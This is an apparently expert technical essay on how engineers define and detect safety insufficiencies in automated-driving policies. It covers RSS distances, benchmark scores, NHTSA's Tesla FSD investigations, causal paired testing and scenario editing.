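The best-known formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. ISO lists their paper in the standard's bibliography. RSS gives the shortest gap at which a car can follow another and still avoid hitting it if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

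d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the calculated safe distance is negative, it is set to zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1 = 78 metres. If the developer assumes that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 48 metres. A policy that follows at 60 metres is therefore insufficient under the first assumption but acceptable under the second.

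The policy isn't always responsible for a short gap, since another car may cut in. RSS therefore also requires that, once the gap is too short, the rear car brake at b_min or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. A policy departs from the specification if it brakes later or more gently than this requires.

This can require braking that few drivers would consider sensible. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s cuts in 40 metres ahead. With the original values, the safe distance is 61 metres, so the rear car must brake even though the gap is already growing, and the driver behind it may not expect that.

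### Traffic rules and their ranking

Safe distances cover only part of driving. To check the rest, researchers translate traffic law into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at each moment. A simple red-light rule is

G(red ∧ behind → X behind),

where G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". If the light is red and the car is behind the stop line, the car must still be behind it a moment later. A car that entered the junction on green is no longer behind the line, so it doesn't break the rule by driving on. The departure D could be the distance the car travels past the line. Where the law allows a right turn on red, the rule needs an exception, and a full traffic code needs a great many.

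Rules can also conflict, as when a child runs into the road and the safest trajectory may cross a solid line. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* in 2019 to deal with such cases. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that assigns a violation score to a trajectory, and an ordering states which rules take priority. A trajectory that crosses the line by 0.8 metres and misses the child ranks above one that keeps to the lane and hits her, because the comparison starts with the more important rule. ISO's definition of a scenario allows for such rankings because it includes "goals and values". Its example of a goal is staying between the lane markings, and its example of a value is putting pedestrians' safety above monetary damage.

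With ranked rules, breaking a rule no longer proves that the policy is insufficient, since every available trajectory may have broken one. The engineer has to show that the car could have followed a higher-ranked trajectory. This means working out which trajectories were physically possible at the time, which takes much more effort than checking the position of a stop line.

### The competent and careful human driver

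UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. Since it was amended in 2022, it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. An active system must comply with local traffic rules and must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision.

To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation's guidance uses a model of a competent and careful human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the car cutting in is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking begins, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, about 21 metres in total. A policy that collides after starting with a 25-metre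 gap has therefore done worse than the model driver, but a collision from 15 metres would not count as preventable because the model driver would also have collided.

The model's main advantage over a rule such as "never collide" is that it doesn't count accidents a good driver couldn't have avoided against a policy. But the guidance gives numbers only for a few motorway situations, such as a car cutting in or braking ahead, and has no comparable figures for how a careful driver approaches a school or a cyclist. It also bases the standard on human reaction times, although an automated system may be able to respond sooner.

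China has also proposed mandatory requirements. In September 2025, its industry ministry published for comment a draft standard for Level 2 driver assistance, which combines driving tests with requirements for monitoring the driver.

### How a written planner reveals its insufficiencies

If a planner has a written specification, engineers can find many of its insufficiencies by reading it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) does this for a motorway planner based on model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, such a planner predicts the car's motion over the next 6 seconds and searches for the lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies a list of constraints. Progress and comfort lower the cost, and the constraints cover collisions, traffic rules and the limits of the tyres.

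They set five requirements. The planner has to deliver a trajectory within 30 milliseconds, and the data in it must be consistent. The trajectory must stay within the limits of the brakes, engine and steering, a real car must be able to follow it, and it must be free of collisions. They then worked through analysis methods recommended in ISO 21448 and arrived at 14 numbered insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, some with several variants. Many follow directly from a line in the specification:

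| What the specification contains | Resulting insufficiency | Triggering condition | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planning horizon of 6 seconds | The car may be unable to stop within the horizon | Stationary traffic just beyond the horizon | A lower maximum speed |
| Collision constraints that leave out the car behind | Sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision | A car following too closely | A heavy penalty on hard braking |
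| A requirement to stay in a lane | The planner can't steer between two lanes in an emergency | An obstacle on the road | A special driving mode |
| A simplified tyre model | The planner may produce a trajectory the car can't follow | Sudden ice, water or oil | A better tyre model and a backup planner |
| No mention of rescue alleys, the gaps that drivers in a traffic jam leave for ambulances | The car may block an ambulance | Congestion | A special driving mode |

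A speed limit follows from the first row. A car that has to stop within 6 seconds can travel no faster than 6 times its deceleration. At the planner's maximum braking of 10 m/s², this is 60 m/s, or 216 km/h. But the original ODD included roads with a friction coefficient of 0.15, on which a car can brake at about 1.5 m/s². The limit there is roughly 32 km/h, while the ODD allowed 130 km/h. Engineers can find this insufficiency by calculation before driving the car. Conrad and Schildbach proposed tying the maximum speed to the available braking, raising the minimum temperature from −20°C to +4°C and restricting the function to stretches of road with a game fence.

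The planner's solver also attaches an exit flag to each result, which shows whether it found an optimal trajectory, found one that is only acceptable, proved that none exists, or failed to find one for some other reason. Any flag other than the first may indicate that a triggering condition has activated an insufficiency. Conrad and Schildbach knew of no specific triggering condition for the last flag, so even a fully specified planner can fail numerically in ways that its designers can't trace to a driving condition.

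The results are still candidates, because the large simulation study needed to confirm many of them was left for future work. The study also separated planning from perception by assuming that the planner receives correct information about the road and other vehicles. Engineers can't make that separation with a monolithic policy.

A learned policy has no list of constraints that an engineer could check to see that the car behind is missing. Its effective planning horizon may depend on the training data in a way nobody chose. It also normally produces a trajectory whether or not a safe one exists, and it has no equivalent of the solver's proof that no safe trajectory exists.

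Some of the requirements still apply to end-to-end policies. An engineer can check any policy's trajectories for a lateral acceleration above 5 m/s², the planner's limit, or simulate whether a car could follow them on a wet road. Neither check needs an object list. Checking for collisions requires the positions of other road users, which the engineer can take from a simulator or a second set of sensors.

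The behavioural definition covers performance insufficiencies but not insufficiencies of specification, because behaviour is measured against the specification. In the rescue alley case, a planner that stays in its lane during a traffic jam blocks the ambulance, yet its departure from the specification is zero because the specification requires it to stay in its lane. To find insufficiencies of specification, the developer has to compare φ itself with the hazard analysis and with what happens on real roads.

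### What driving benchmarks count as a violation

Closed-loop benchmarks contain the behaviour specifications that researchers use most for end-to-end policies. In Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, the main result is a driving score. For each route, it is

score = R × ∏ pᵢ^nᵢ,

where R is the percentage of the route completed, nᵢ is the number of violations of type i and pᵢ is the penalty factor for that type. CARLA's usual factors are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for ignoring a stop sign. The benchmark averages the score over its routes.

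A policy that completes a route but runs one red light scores 70, the same as a policy that stops safely after 70% of the route and does not continue. These results are very different for a SOTIF analysis, so the engineer needs separate violation counts. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that a policy completes in time without a violation, which is closer to the definition in this section.

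Scores have risen quickly. Bench2Drive reported a score of about 46 for UniAD, the modular end-to-end policy, in 2024. The SimLingo paper reported about 85 in 2025, with a success rate of 67%, and the paper on LEAD, a newer policy trained by imitation, has since reported about 95. Even a score of 95 leaves room for a worrying number of violations. If a policy completed every route and its only violations were running red lights, at most one per route, an average of 95 would mean that it ran a red light on one route in six. The routes are short and each contains a deliberately difficult situation, so this figure can't be converted into violations per kilometre of normal driving.

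NAVSIM, the non-reactive benchmark, calculates its original score differently:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is zero if the policy's vehicle causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score zero. The other terms measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Running a red light doesn't lower the score unless it leads to a collision or a near miss, so the score provides almost no evidence about whether a policy obeys red lights. NAVSIM's developers later added traffic lights and driving direction to an extended version.

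Other benchmarks use different specifications. According to Guan and colleagues, nuPlan combines safety, progress and comfort with indicators for traffic rules, while WOD-E2E, a benchmark of rare situations, scores a trajectory by how closely it matches those human raters preferred. The WOD-E2E score resembles the careful-driver standard, except that it relies on raters' judgements of examples instead of a written standard. Guan and colleagues caution that these preferences depend on the raters' instructions and on how the benchmark presents each scenario.

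### Why a small trajectory error can hide a violation

The most common open-loop measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions and those of the recorded human driver. It also uses the human's path as a specification. This specification is poor because an illegal plan can have a lower error than a safe one. Suppose a recorded driver stops at a red light and researchers compare positions every half second for 3 seconds. One plan matches the driver until the last two points, where it is 1 metre and then 2 metres too far ahead, past the stop line, so its average error is 0.5 metres. Another plan brakes earlier and stops safely 3 metres before the line, with errors of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 metres. Its average error is 1.4 metres, nearly three times as large.

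Real policies show the same mismatch. In the 2024 Bench2Drive results, UniAD had a lower average open-loop error (0.73 metres) than TCP (1.70 metres), an older and simpler policy that predicts both a trajectory and control commands. But the trajectory version of TCP drove better in the simulator, scoring about 60 to UniAD's 46, with a success rate of 30% to UniAD's 16%.

Guan and colleagues give other reasons for this besides accumulating errors. Measuring distance from a single recorded path penalises other valid choices, such as passing a parked van a little earlier. The result of a closed-loop test also depends on the controller that turns the trajectory into steering and braking. They also cite *Is Ego Status All You Need?*, whose experiments showed that a policy can do well in open-loop tests by relying heavily on the car's own speed and motion instead of its camera images.

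Guan and colleagues report that safety-aware open-loop scores such as NAVSIM's correlate with Bench2Drive's driving score better than displacement error does. But the rankings still disagree in places, and some components of the score saturate, so they no longer separate good policies from better ones. An engineer can reasonably use such a score to choose which scenarios to run in closed loop, but using it as evidence that the policy has no insufficiency would be risky. Closed-loop simulation isn't conclusive either, since a policy may behave differently on real images.

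### Two investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) from two starting points. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla has described it as end-to-end since version 12, which it released widely in early 2024, but the investigations also cover older versions.

One NHTSA investigation started from a road condition, reduced visibility. In October 2024, the agency had reports of four crashes in that condition, one of them fatal, and described the problem as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to it. By March 2026, it had found nine crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), its closing summary of this first stage, describes the problem more narrowly as a failure of FSD's system for detecting degraded camera visibility, which in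 glare or airborne dust did not detect the problem or warn the driver in time.

Tesla had begun updating the detection system in June 2024. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla's responses disclosed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects that the true number is higher, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified consistently.

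On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough investigation. NHTSA will also examine six more incidents that may be related, according to the analysis's opening document (NHTSA, 2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Electrek. One request concerns a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The case appears to still be open.

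NHTSA's second investigation, opened on 7 October 2025, started from the vehicle's behaviour. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. In most, the car drove through a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a car with FSD engaged had entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after stopping completely.

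NHTSA could list these incidents without knowing what FSD had perceived, because a red light and a car in the junction are enough to establish the violation. The visibility investigation needed evidence of glare or dust at each crash, and some of that evidence was missing. However, it led to a particular part of the system that Tesla could improve, whereas the traffic-law incidents may have many causes. Some drivers complained that FSD had displayed the wrong signal state, which suggests a perception problem. A car that stops at a red light and then sets off may have misread the light, responded to the signal for another lane or copied a neighbouring car.

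Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the problem there may be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action to address it. If that action was specific to the junction, similar junctions elsewhere would still be as dangerous as before.

NHTSA has also had to look for causes. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), it set out to assess whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them appropriately. The letter appears to be the latest public document on the traffic-law investigation, and there is no sign yet that the investigation has been upgraded or closed.

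The 58 incidents and the nine crashes don't show which problem is more common, because 44 of the 58 are drivers' complaints, while every visibility case was a crash. Because FSD needs a supervising driver, NHTSA is asking whether the car gave the driver enough warning to intervene, so a traffic violation isn't automatically the hazard that concerns the agency. A complete behaviour specification for a Level 2 system would therefore also have to cover how suddenly the car does something unexpected.

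A newer case has a simpler specification, the speed limit. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The departure from the specification is a single number, the car's speed minus the limit. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, which is based on three video links and covers about 1,000 vehicles.

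### A car that stops only because the car ahead stopped

Suppose a policy can't recognise traffic lights but reliably stops behind stationary cars. If it approaches a red light behind another car and that car stops, the policy stops too, and its trajectory meets the specification.

The definition still classifies the policy correctly, because it covers every scenario in the ODD. In town, the policy's car will eventually be the first to reach a red light, and it will drive through. The policy was therefore already insufficient while it was waiting behind the other car. The triggering condition is unusual because it includes the absence of a car to follow.

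A test programme can easily miss that a policy ignores traffic lights. Suppose that in 90 of 100 recorded approaches to a red light, another car is already waiting at the line. A policy that ignores the light but stops behind other cars will pass at least those 90 tests, so its overall pass rate mostly measures how often a car was waiting. If the engineers look only at the ten approaches with no car ahead, the pass rate may be zero.

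The policy can also pass an open-loop test without using the cameras. The recorded human driver was already slowing down for the light, so the policy can predict a stop from the car's own speed by continuing the deceleration. *Is Ego Status All You Need?* identified this shortcut.

Engineers can expose the shortcut by changing one thing at a time in a closed-loop simulation. They can remove the car ahead, or make it run the red light and see whether the policy follows. They can also turn the light green while the car ahead stays put, to check that the policy doesn't start moving on the light alone. Guan and colleagues' Fail2Drive benchmark uses paired scenarios of this general kind, and strong policies can do much worse on the changed version. Engineers use scenario-based analysis to link such differences to a triggering condition.

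Under the behavioural definition, the policy's wrong reason for stopping matters only if it leads to a wrong trajectory somewhere in the ODD. A strict critic could object that the policy is already defective in the run where it stops. The behavioural definition seems right for a function that works only in motorway traffic jams, where there are no traffic lights. In a town, the wrong reason does lead to a wrong trajectory, so the policy is defective on both views, but an engineer who could see the reason would need only one run to notice.

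### Is a violation enough without its cause?

The main objection to the behavioural definition, as in the road-sign case, is that a violation shows that something is wrong but not why. Defenders can reply that ISO 21448 requires no more at vehicle level, where its causal chain has no output insufficiency.

Defining an insufficiency by the vehicle's behaviour is a workable reading of the standard, but the definition can be circular. If an insufficiency is just a tendency to misbehave, then saying that the car ran a red light because of an insufficiency only repeats that it ran the light. This is a fair objection to a description as vague as "sometimes runs red lights". It is less of a problem for "runs red lights when there is no car ahead to follow", because that description predicts what the car will do at the next empty junction and could be proved wrong. A behavioural finding is therefore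 useful to the extent that it includes the conditions under which the policy fails.

How much the missing cause matters also depends on what the developer wants to do next. Clause 8 of the standard covers modifying the system, restricting the function and handing control to the driver. A developer who knows only that the policy runs red lights can restrict it to motorways. Conrad and Schildbach's temperature limit similarly keeps the car away from ice without making the planner better at driving on it. To impose such restrictions, the developer doesn't need to explain the failure but does need to know its conditions well enough to exclude them.

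The developer still needs to know the cause to repair the policy, as with the car that braked at the road sign. A developer who knows only the violation can try a remedy and rerun the tests, but if the results improve, the remedy may have worked or the policy may have learned a new shortcut that the tests don't cover.

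## Defining insufficiency by the scenarios in which the policy fails

An engineer who has seen a policy run a red light will want to know when it does so. Scenario-based analysis makes the answer part of the definition. An insufficiency is a region of scenario space in which hazardous behaviour is too probable. Scenario space has one dimension for each factor that the engineer can vary, such as the height of the sun, the density of traffic or the colour of the vehicle ahead. A region R counts as an insufficiency if

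P(H | R) > p₀,

where H is hazardous behaviour according to the developer's behaviour specification, and p₀ is the highest acceptable probability. H has a probability because R leaves many details open, such as the exact positions of other cars, and the policy may cope with some of them and not others. The developer has to choose p₀. It should be lower for regions that cars enter often or in which a failure would do severe harm.

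A triggering condition is then a factor that raises the probability of H when the engineer changes only that factor. This definition fits ISO's wording well, because a condition that "initiates" a reaction must be a cause of it.

### Changing one factor and nothing else

In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for causal claims, the definition is a difference between two interventions:

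effect of X = P(H | do(X = 1)) − P(H | do(X = 0))

Here do(X = 1) means that the engineer imposes the factor, for example by lowering the simulated sun, and do(X = 0) means that the engineer sets it to its normal value. X is a triggering condition if the difference is positive.

Recordings of ordinary driving give a different quantity, P(H | X = 1) − P(H | X = 0), which compares trips that happened to have a low sun with trips that didn't. Suppose a car brakes dangerously on 2 of every 1,000 trips in heavy traffic and 1 of every 1,000 in light traffic, regardless of the sun's height. Suppose also that 80% of low-sun trips are in heavy traffic, because the sun is low at rush hour, but only 30% of other trips are. The records will then show dangerous braking on 1.8 of every 1,000 low-sun trips and 1.3 of every 1,000 other trips, even though the sun has no effect.

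Statisticians call this confounding. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) describe the usual correction in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*. The tester draws a diagram of what may affect what, finds the variables that influence both the factor and the outcome, and compares only cases in which those variables match. This works for traffic density if someone recorded it. In a simulator, the engineer can instead lower the sun and leave the traffic unchanged.

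Some test software already supports this comparison. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes adding triggering conditions to a commercial tool for generating test scenarios. The engineer selects a potential triggering condition, runs the resulting tests and compares the results with the function's nominal performance (without the condition). If the difference is large enough, the potential triggering condition becomes an established one. The tests also indicate the threshold at which the condition starts to affect performance. Conrad and Schildbach illustrate the same idea with a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. They draw one scene that the system handles and another in which it brakes too late for a slower car ahead on a bend.

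*CorrectAD* (2025) uses a quicker method to look for the cause of a failure. After an end-to-end policy has collided, a vision-language model is given images from six directions and the planned path, and prompted to attribute the collision to the foreground, the background or the weather, with a confidence score. The method doesn't test this attribution by changing the weather, and the glare would be visible in the images whether or not it contributed to the collision, so the result is at best a candidate cause.

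Changing one condition and nothing else is difficult because a single weather setting can change several conditions at once. In the tool suite, heavy snow limits visibility to 500 metres, restricts the light level and multiplies the road's friction by 0.8. If the policy fails in simulated snow, the engineer doesn't know whether the problem was in perception or in braking. Snow at night adds a second restriction on the light level, and the tool applies the stricter one. An engineer can treat these effects as one factor, which is realistic, or vary them separately, which is more informative but produces some weather that never occurs.

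### A low sun and a pale lorry

In an invented example, engineers run 2,000 pairs of simulations of a motorway policy. The runs in each pair differ only in the sun's position, which is low and ahead in one and high in the other. They use collisions as a proxy for hazardous behaviour.

| Scenes | Pairs | Collisions with low sun | Collisions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 18 (0.9%) | 3 (0.15%) |
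| With a pale lorry ahead | 400 | 16 (4%) | 1 (0.25%) |
| Without a pale lorry | 1,600 | 2 (0.125%) | 2 (0.125%) |

The top row suggests that a low sun is a triggering condition, with an effect of 0.75 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. If no pair collided in both versions, 21 pairs had a collision in exactly one version, split 18 to 3. Tossing a fair coin 21 times would give a split at least that uneven only about 1.5 times in 1,000.

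The other rows show that this description is wrong. When no pale lorry is present, the low sun has no measurable effect, with 2 collisions in 1,600 runs both with and without it. When a pale lorry is present, the low sun raises the collision rate from 0.25% to 4%. The triggering condition is therefore a low sun and a pale lorry together.

Foster and colleagues handle such cases with an interaction term. If X is 1 for a low sun and Z is 1 for a pale lorry, the collision rate in percentage points is

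0.125 + 0·X + 0.125·Z + 3.75·X·Z.

Nearly all of the risk is in the last term, which is zero unless both factors are present. Leaving out such a term can badly distort a result. In one test, Foster and colleagues estimated CARLA's penalty factor for hitting a vehicle, whose true value is 0.60. Without a term for the interaction between route completion and driving outside the lane, their estimate for one policy was 0.48.

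The average effect of 0.75 points also depends on the choice of scenes. Pale lorries appeared in a fifth of them, and a fifth of 3.75 is 0.75. If they had appeared in one scene in 50, the policy would have been just as dangerous behind a pale lorry, but the average effect would have been 0.075 points. The engineers would then have expected one or two extra collisions in 2,000 runs, which they could easily have dismissed.

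The engineers changed only the sun, so they have not yet shown that the lorry's paleness matters. The scenes with pale lorries may also have had higher speeds or shorter gaps. To find out, they should rerun the 400 scenes with the same lorry painted dark. They should also test new scenes, because they noticed the lorries only after looking at the collisions, and a pattern found by dividing 18 collisions in many ways could be chance.

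Pairing also requires the simulator to repeat everything the engineers didn't change. CARLA does not guarantee this. Foster and colleagues report that its pedestrians move randomly even when the random seed is the same. A sensible precaution is to run the unchanged version twice and count how often the results differ.

### Finding candidate conditions

The engineers in the example chose to vary the sun. In practice, most engineers start with a list of factors they could vary. They can use the scenario factors in ISO 21448's annex, and another common aid is a model that divides a scenario into six layers: the road with its signs and markings, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information such as transmitted traffic-light states. The sun belongs to the fifth layer and the lorry to the fourth, so engineers who work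 through each layer separately could list both but never combine them.

Combinatorial sampling addresses this problem. Twenty factors that are each either present or absent give 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If every pair of factors only has to occur in all four of its possible settings, a set of eight tests, called a covering array, is enough. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds a minimum set of scenarios this way for pairs or triples of influential factors and adds cases at the boundaries of their ranges. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a longer procedure. Combinatorial testing first selects ranges, such as a gap of 20 to 30 metres. Random sampling then picks exact values according to how often they occur in traffic, and a clustering algorithm reduces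 these to a few representative hazardous scenarios. Experts still have to choose the parameters, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* lists among the method's difficulties.

Covering arrays suit ordinary software, where a bad combination of settings usually fails every time, but a driving policy may fail only occasionally. Suppose a policy collides in 4% of its encounters with a low sun and a pale lorry. Eight tests would include that combination about twice, so they would have about an 8% chance of producing a collision.

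Adaptive search makes better use of the runs by choosing new scenes based on earlier results. *FATE-VLA* (2026), a test generator for vision-language-action models, starts by exploring, then trains a random forest to predict which new scenes are likely to cause a failure and retrains it after each run. It also keeps sampling varied scenes to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses estimated causal effects to direct the search. Its tool, Causal-Fuzzer, changes the routes and speeds of surrounding vehicles, concentrating on vehicles that seem to influence the car's actions or cause a violation. It makes few changes to a vehicle in the opposite carriageway that affects nothing. On Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system, the tool found an average of 98.4 distinct violations, compared with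 42.4 for the best alternative, and reached its first critical scenario after 32.1 attempts instead of 71.5. The search uses only the positions and movements of vehicles, so it should also work on an end-to-end policy. But the tool infers causal effects from records of each run and does not repeat the run without the vehicle in question. This is good enough to guide a search, but confirming a triggering condition would require the repeat run.

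Search results support the suspicion that a single factor is often not enough to define a triggering condition. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compared interactions that led to failures, again on Apollo, with those that didn't. Most failures came from combinations of distance, speed and timing, some of which looked harmless, and rarely from one extreme value such as a very short time to collision. In one scenario, failures occurred with other vehicles more than 150 metres away.

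Two problems arise when the search controls other road users. If the policy slows down before a simulated car is due to cut in, the cut-in may never happen, and the policy is wrongly recorded as having handled it. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore measures how often the intended event occurred separately from how the policy responded. It tests six driving policies in CARLA, including one end-to-end policy that drives from camera images. The search can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) checks each collision against several careful-driver models from regulations, so that engineers can separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

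A search also distorts frequencies, because it favours scenarios in which the policy is likely to fail. If half of its runs contain a low sun and a pale lorry but only 1 in 500 stretches of real motorway driving does, engineers must weight each of those runs by 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004 when they estimate how often the policy fails in traffic. To calculate that weight, they need to know how common the combination is in real driving.

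### Editing recorded scenes

A simulator can change any factor in its catalogue, but its images are synthetic. Scene editing starts from a real recording and changes part of it. In neural reconstruction, a network learns a 3D scene from recorded images and renders it from new viewpoints, so a policy can leave the recorded path. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), an early use of this technique for safety tests, inserted vehicles on a collision course into reconstructed scenes. Two leading end-to-end planners of the time failed severely despite perceiving their surroundings accurately.

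In generative editing, a model alters images according to an instruction. *SparseWAM* (2026) uses this to make four types of edit, with 400 pairs of original and edited images for each. The first removes the car ahead from scenes in which the driving car follows it at 5 to 30 metres. The second inserts a pedestrian on roads with nothing within 40 metres ahead. The other two turn the car-following scenes into night or heavy rain, with an instruction to leave the layout and all objects unchanged. The removal edit is almost exactly the test needed to find out whether a policy stops at a red light only because the car ahead stopped, but it is only an open-loop test because it uses single images.

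The model may alter other parts of the scene even when instructed not to. *SparseWAM* warns that an edit can fail silently by leaving the target partly visible, altering unrelated vehicles or the road, or adding visible artefacts. If the policy then reacts differently, an artefact may be the reason. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) tries to prevent this by editing only a small region of a scene and keeping the light, weather, road and other traffic fixed. A vision-language model then reviews each edit for plausibility and for consistency between cameras, but it may overlook something the driving policy reacts to.

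Other edits change the scene's physics or the behaviour of its road users. *TerrainForge* (2026) changes the shape of the road and applies the same change to the vehicle's dynamics, the scene's geometry and the camera's motion, because a real bump would also shake the camera. *CounterScene* (2026) identifies the road user whose behaviour kept a recorded scene safe, such as a driver who gave way when merging, and changes that behaviour until a collision occurs.

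Replayed traffic can distort the results because it doesn't react to the policy. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in reconstructed scenes with this kind of traffic. If the policy stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it. An engineer comparing two versions of such a scene could mistake a slightly slower start for a triggering condition.

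### Paired tests of end-to-end policies

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies the definition almost directly to learned policies. The benchmark consists of 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average route length of 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same location and traffic but includes one deliberate change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign. Gerstenecker et al. ran seven learned policies on every route with three random seeds.

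| Policy | Success rate, standard route | Success rate, changed route | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

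The average relative drop for the learned policies was 22.8%. The rule-based expert, which receives perfect information from the simulator, hardly got worse, so most of the changed routes were solvable.

The most informative results come from removing a single cue. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, scored 33 out of 100 on one type of construction site and 0 without the main warning sign, even though the obstacle was still there. (The score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate.) PlanT 2.0 relied on the traffic cones instead, and without them its score fell from 100 to 0. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it is not strictly end-to-end, and its failure can't be a perception error. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane.

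In these cases, as with the policy that needs a car to follow, the triggering condition is that something is missing. Few people would include "no warning sign" in a list of adverse conditions.

The average score of the four strongest policies fell by only 7.2% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked different, but by 53.6% when they had to do something new, such as wait behind pedestrians or stop at a completely blocked road. Some of the measured failures are less serious than they look. Stickers and snow on stop signs raised SimLingo's stop violations from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but it still recognised the signs. CARLA penalised it for stopping further from the line.

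The 100 pairs cover 17 classes of scenario, so each class has about six pairs and, with three seeds, about 18 runs per version. That is enough to establish a fall from 100 to 0 but not to measure a small effect. Some changes also alter more than one property. A crocodile differs from a pedestrian in shape, height, colour and gait, and any of these could be why a policy hits it.

*Safe2Drive* (2026) studies adverse conditions without using pairs, by grouping the violations of SimLingo and LEAD in 100 scenarios by weather. Running red lights was the characteristic failure in daytime. On stormy nights SimLingo in particular left its lane or hit things, and in fog at dusk LEAD tended to get stuck. The study attributes the difference between the two policies to their sensors, because LEAD has radar and lidar while SimLingo has only cameras. This is plausible, but the policies also differ in architecture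 and training, so a cleaner test would be to train one of them with and without the extra sensors.

### Conditions between the test cases

All of these comparisons treat a factor as present or absent, but some factors, such as fog density and the sun's height, vary continuously. A policy that copes with no fog and with thick fog might still fail in light fog.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied this possibility with learned steering in CARLA. They used two roads, a motorway-like loop and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road they trained two small networks, one on clear conditions only and one on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Each network steered from the images of a single front camera, while a conventional controller held the speed at 20 mph. A car failed if it strayed more than 0.67 metres from the centre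 of its lane, where its side would cross the line.

They drove each network for three laps in each condition. Then they calculated how it would steer at strengths they had not driven. At each of many points along the road they rendered one clear image and one with the condition at full strength, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The image is clear at s = 0, shows the full condition at s = 1, and is an equal mixture of the two at s = 0.5. Bound propagation uses the network's trained weights to calculate limits that the steering cannot exceed for any s in a given range, though these limits may be wider than necessary.

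They also needed to know how much steering error was too much. If the car travels at speed v, has a wheelbase L and holds a small steering error Δδ for a time T, it moves sideways by about

y = v²T²·Δδ / (2L).

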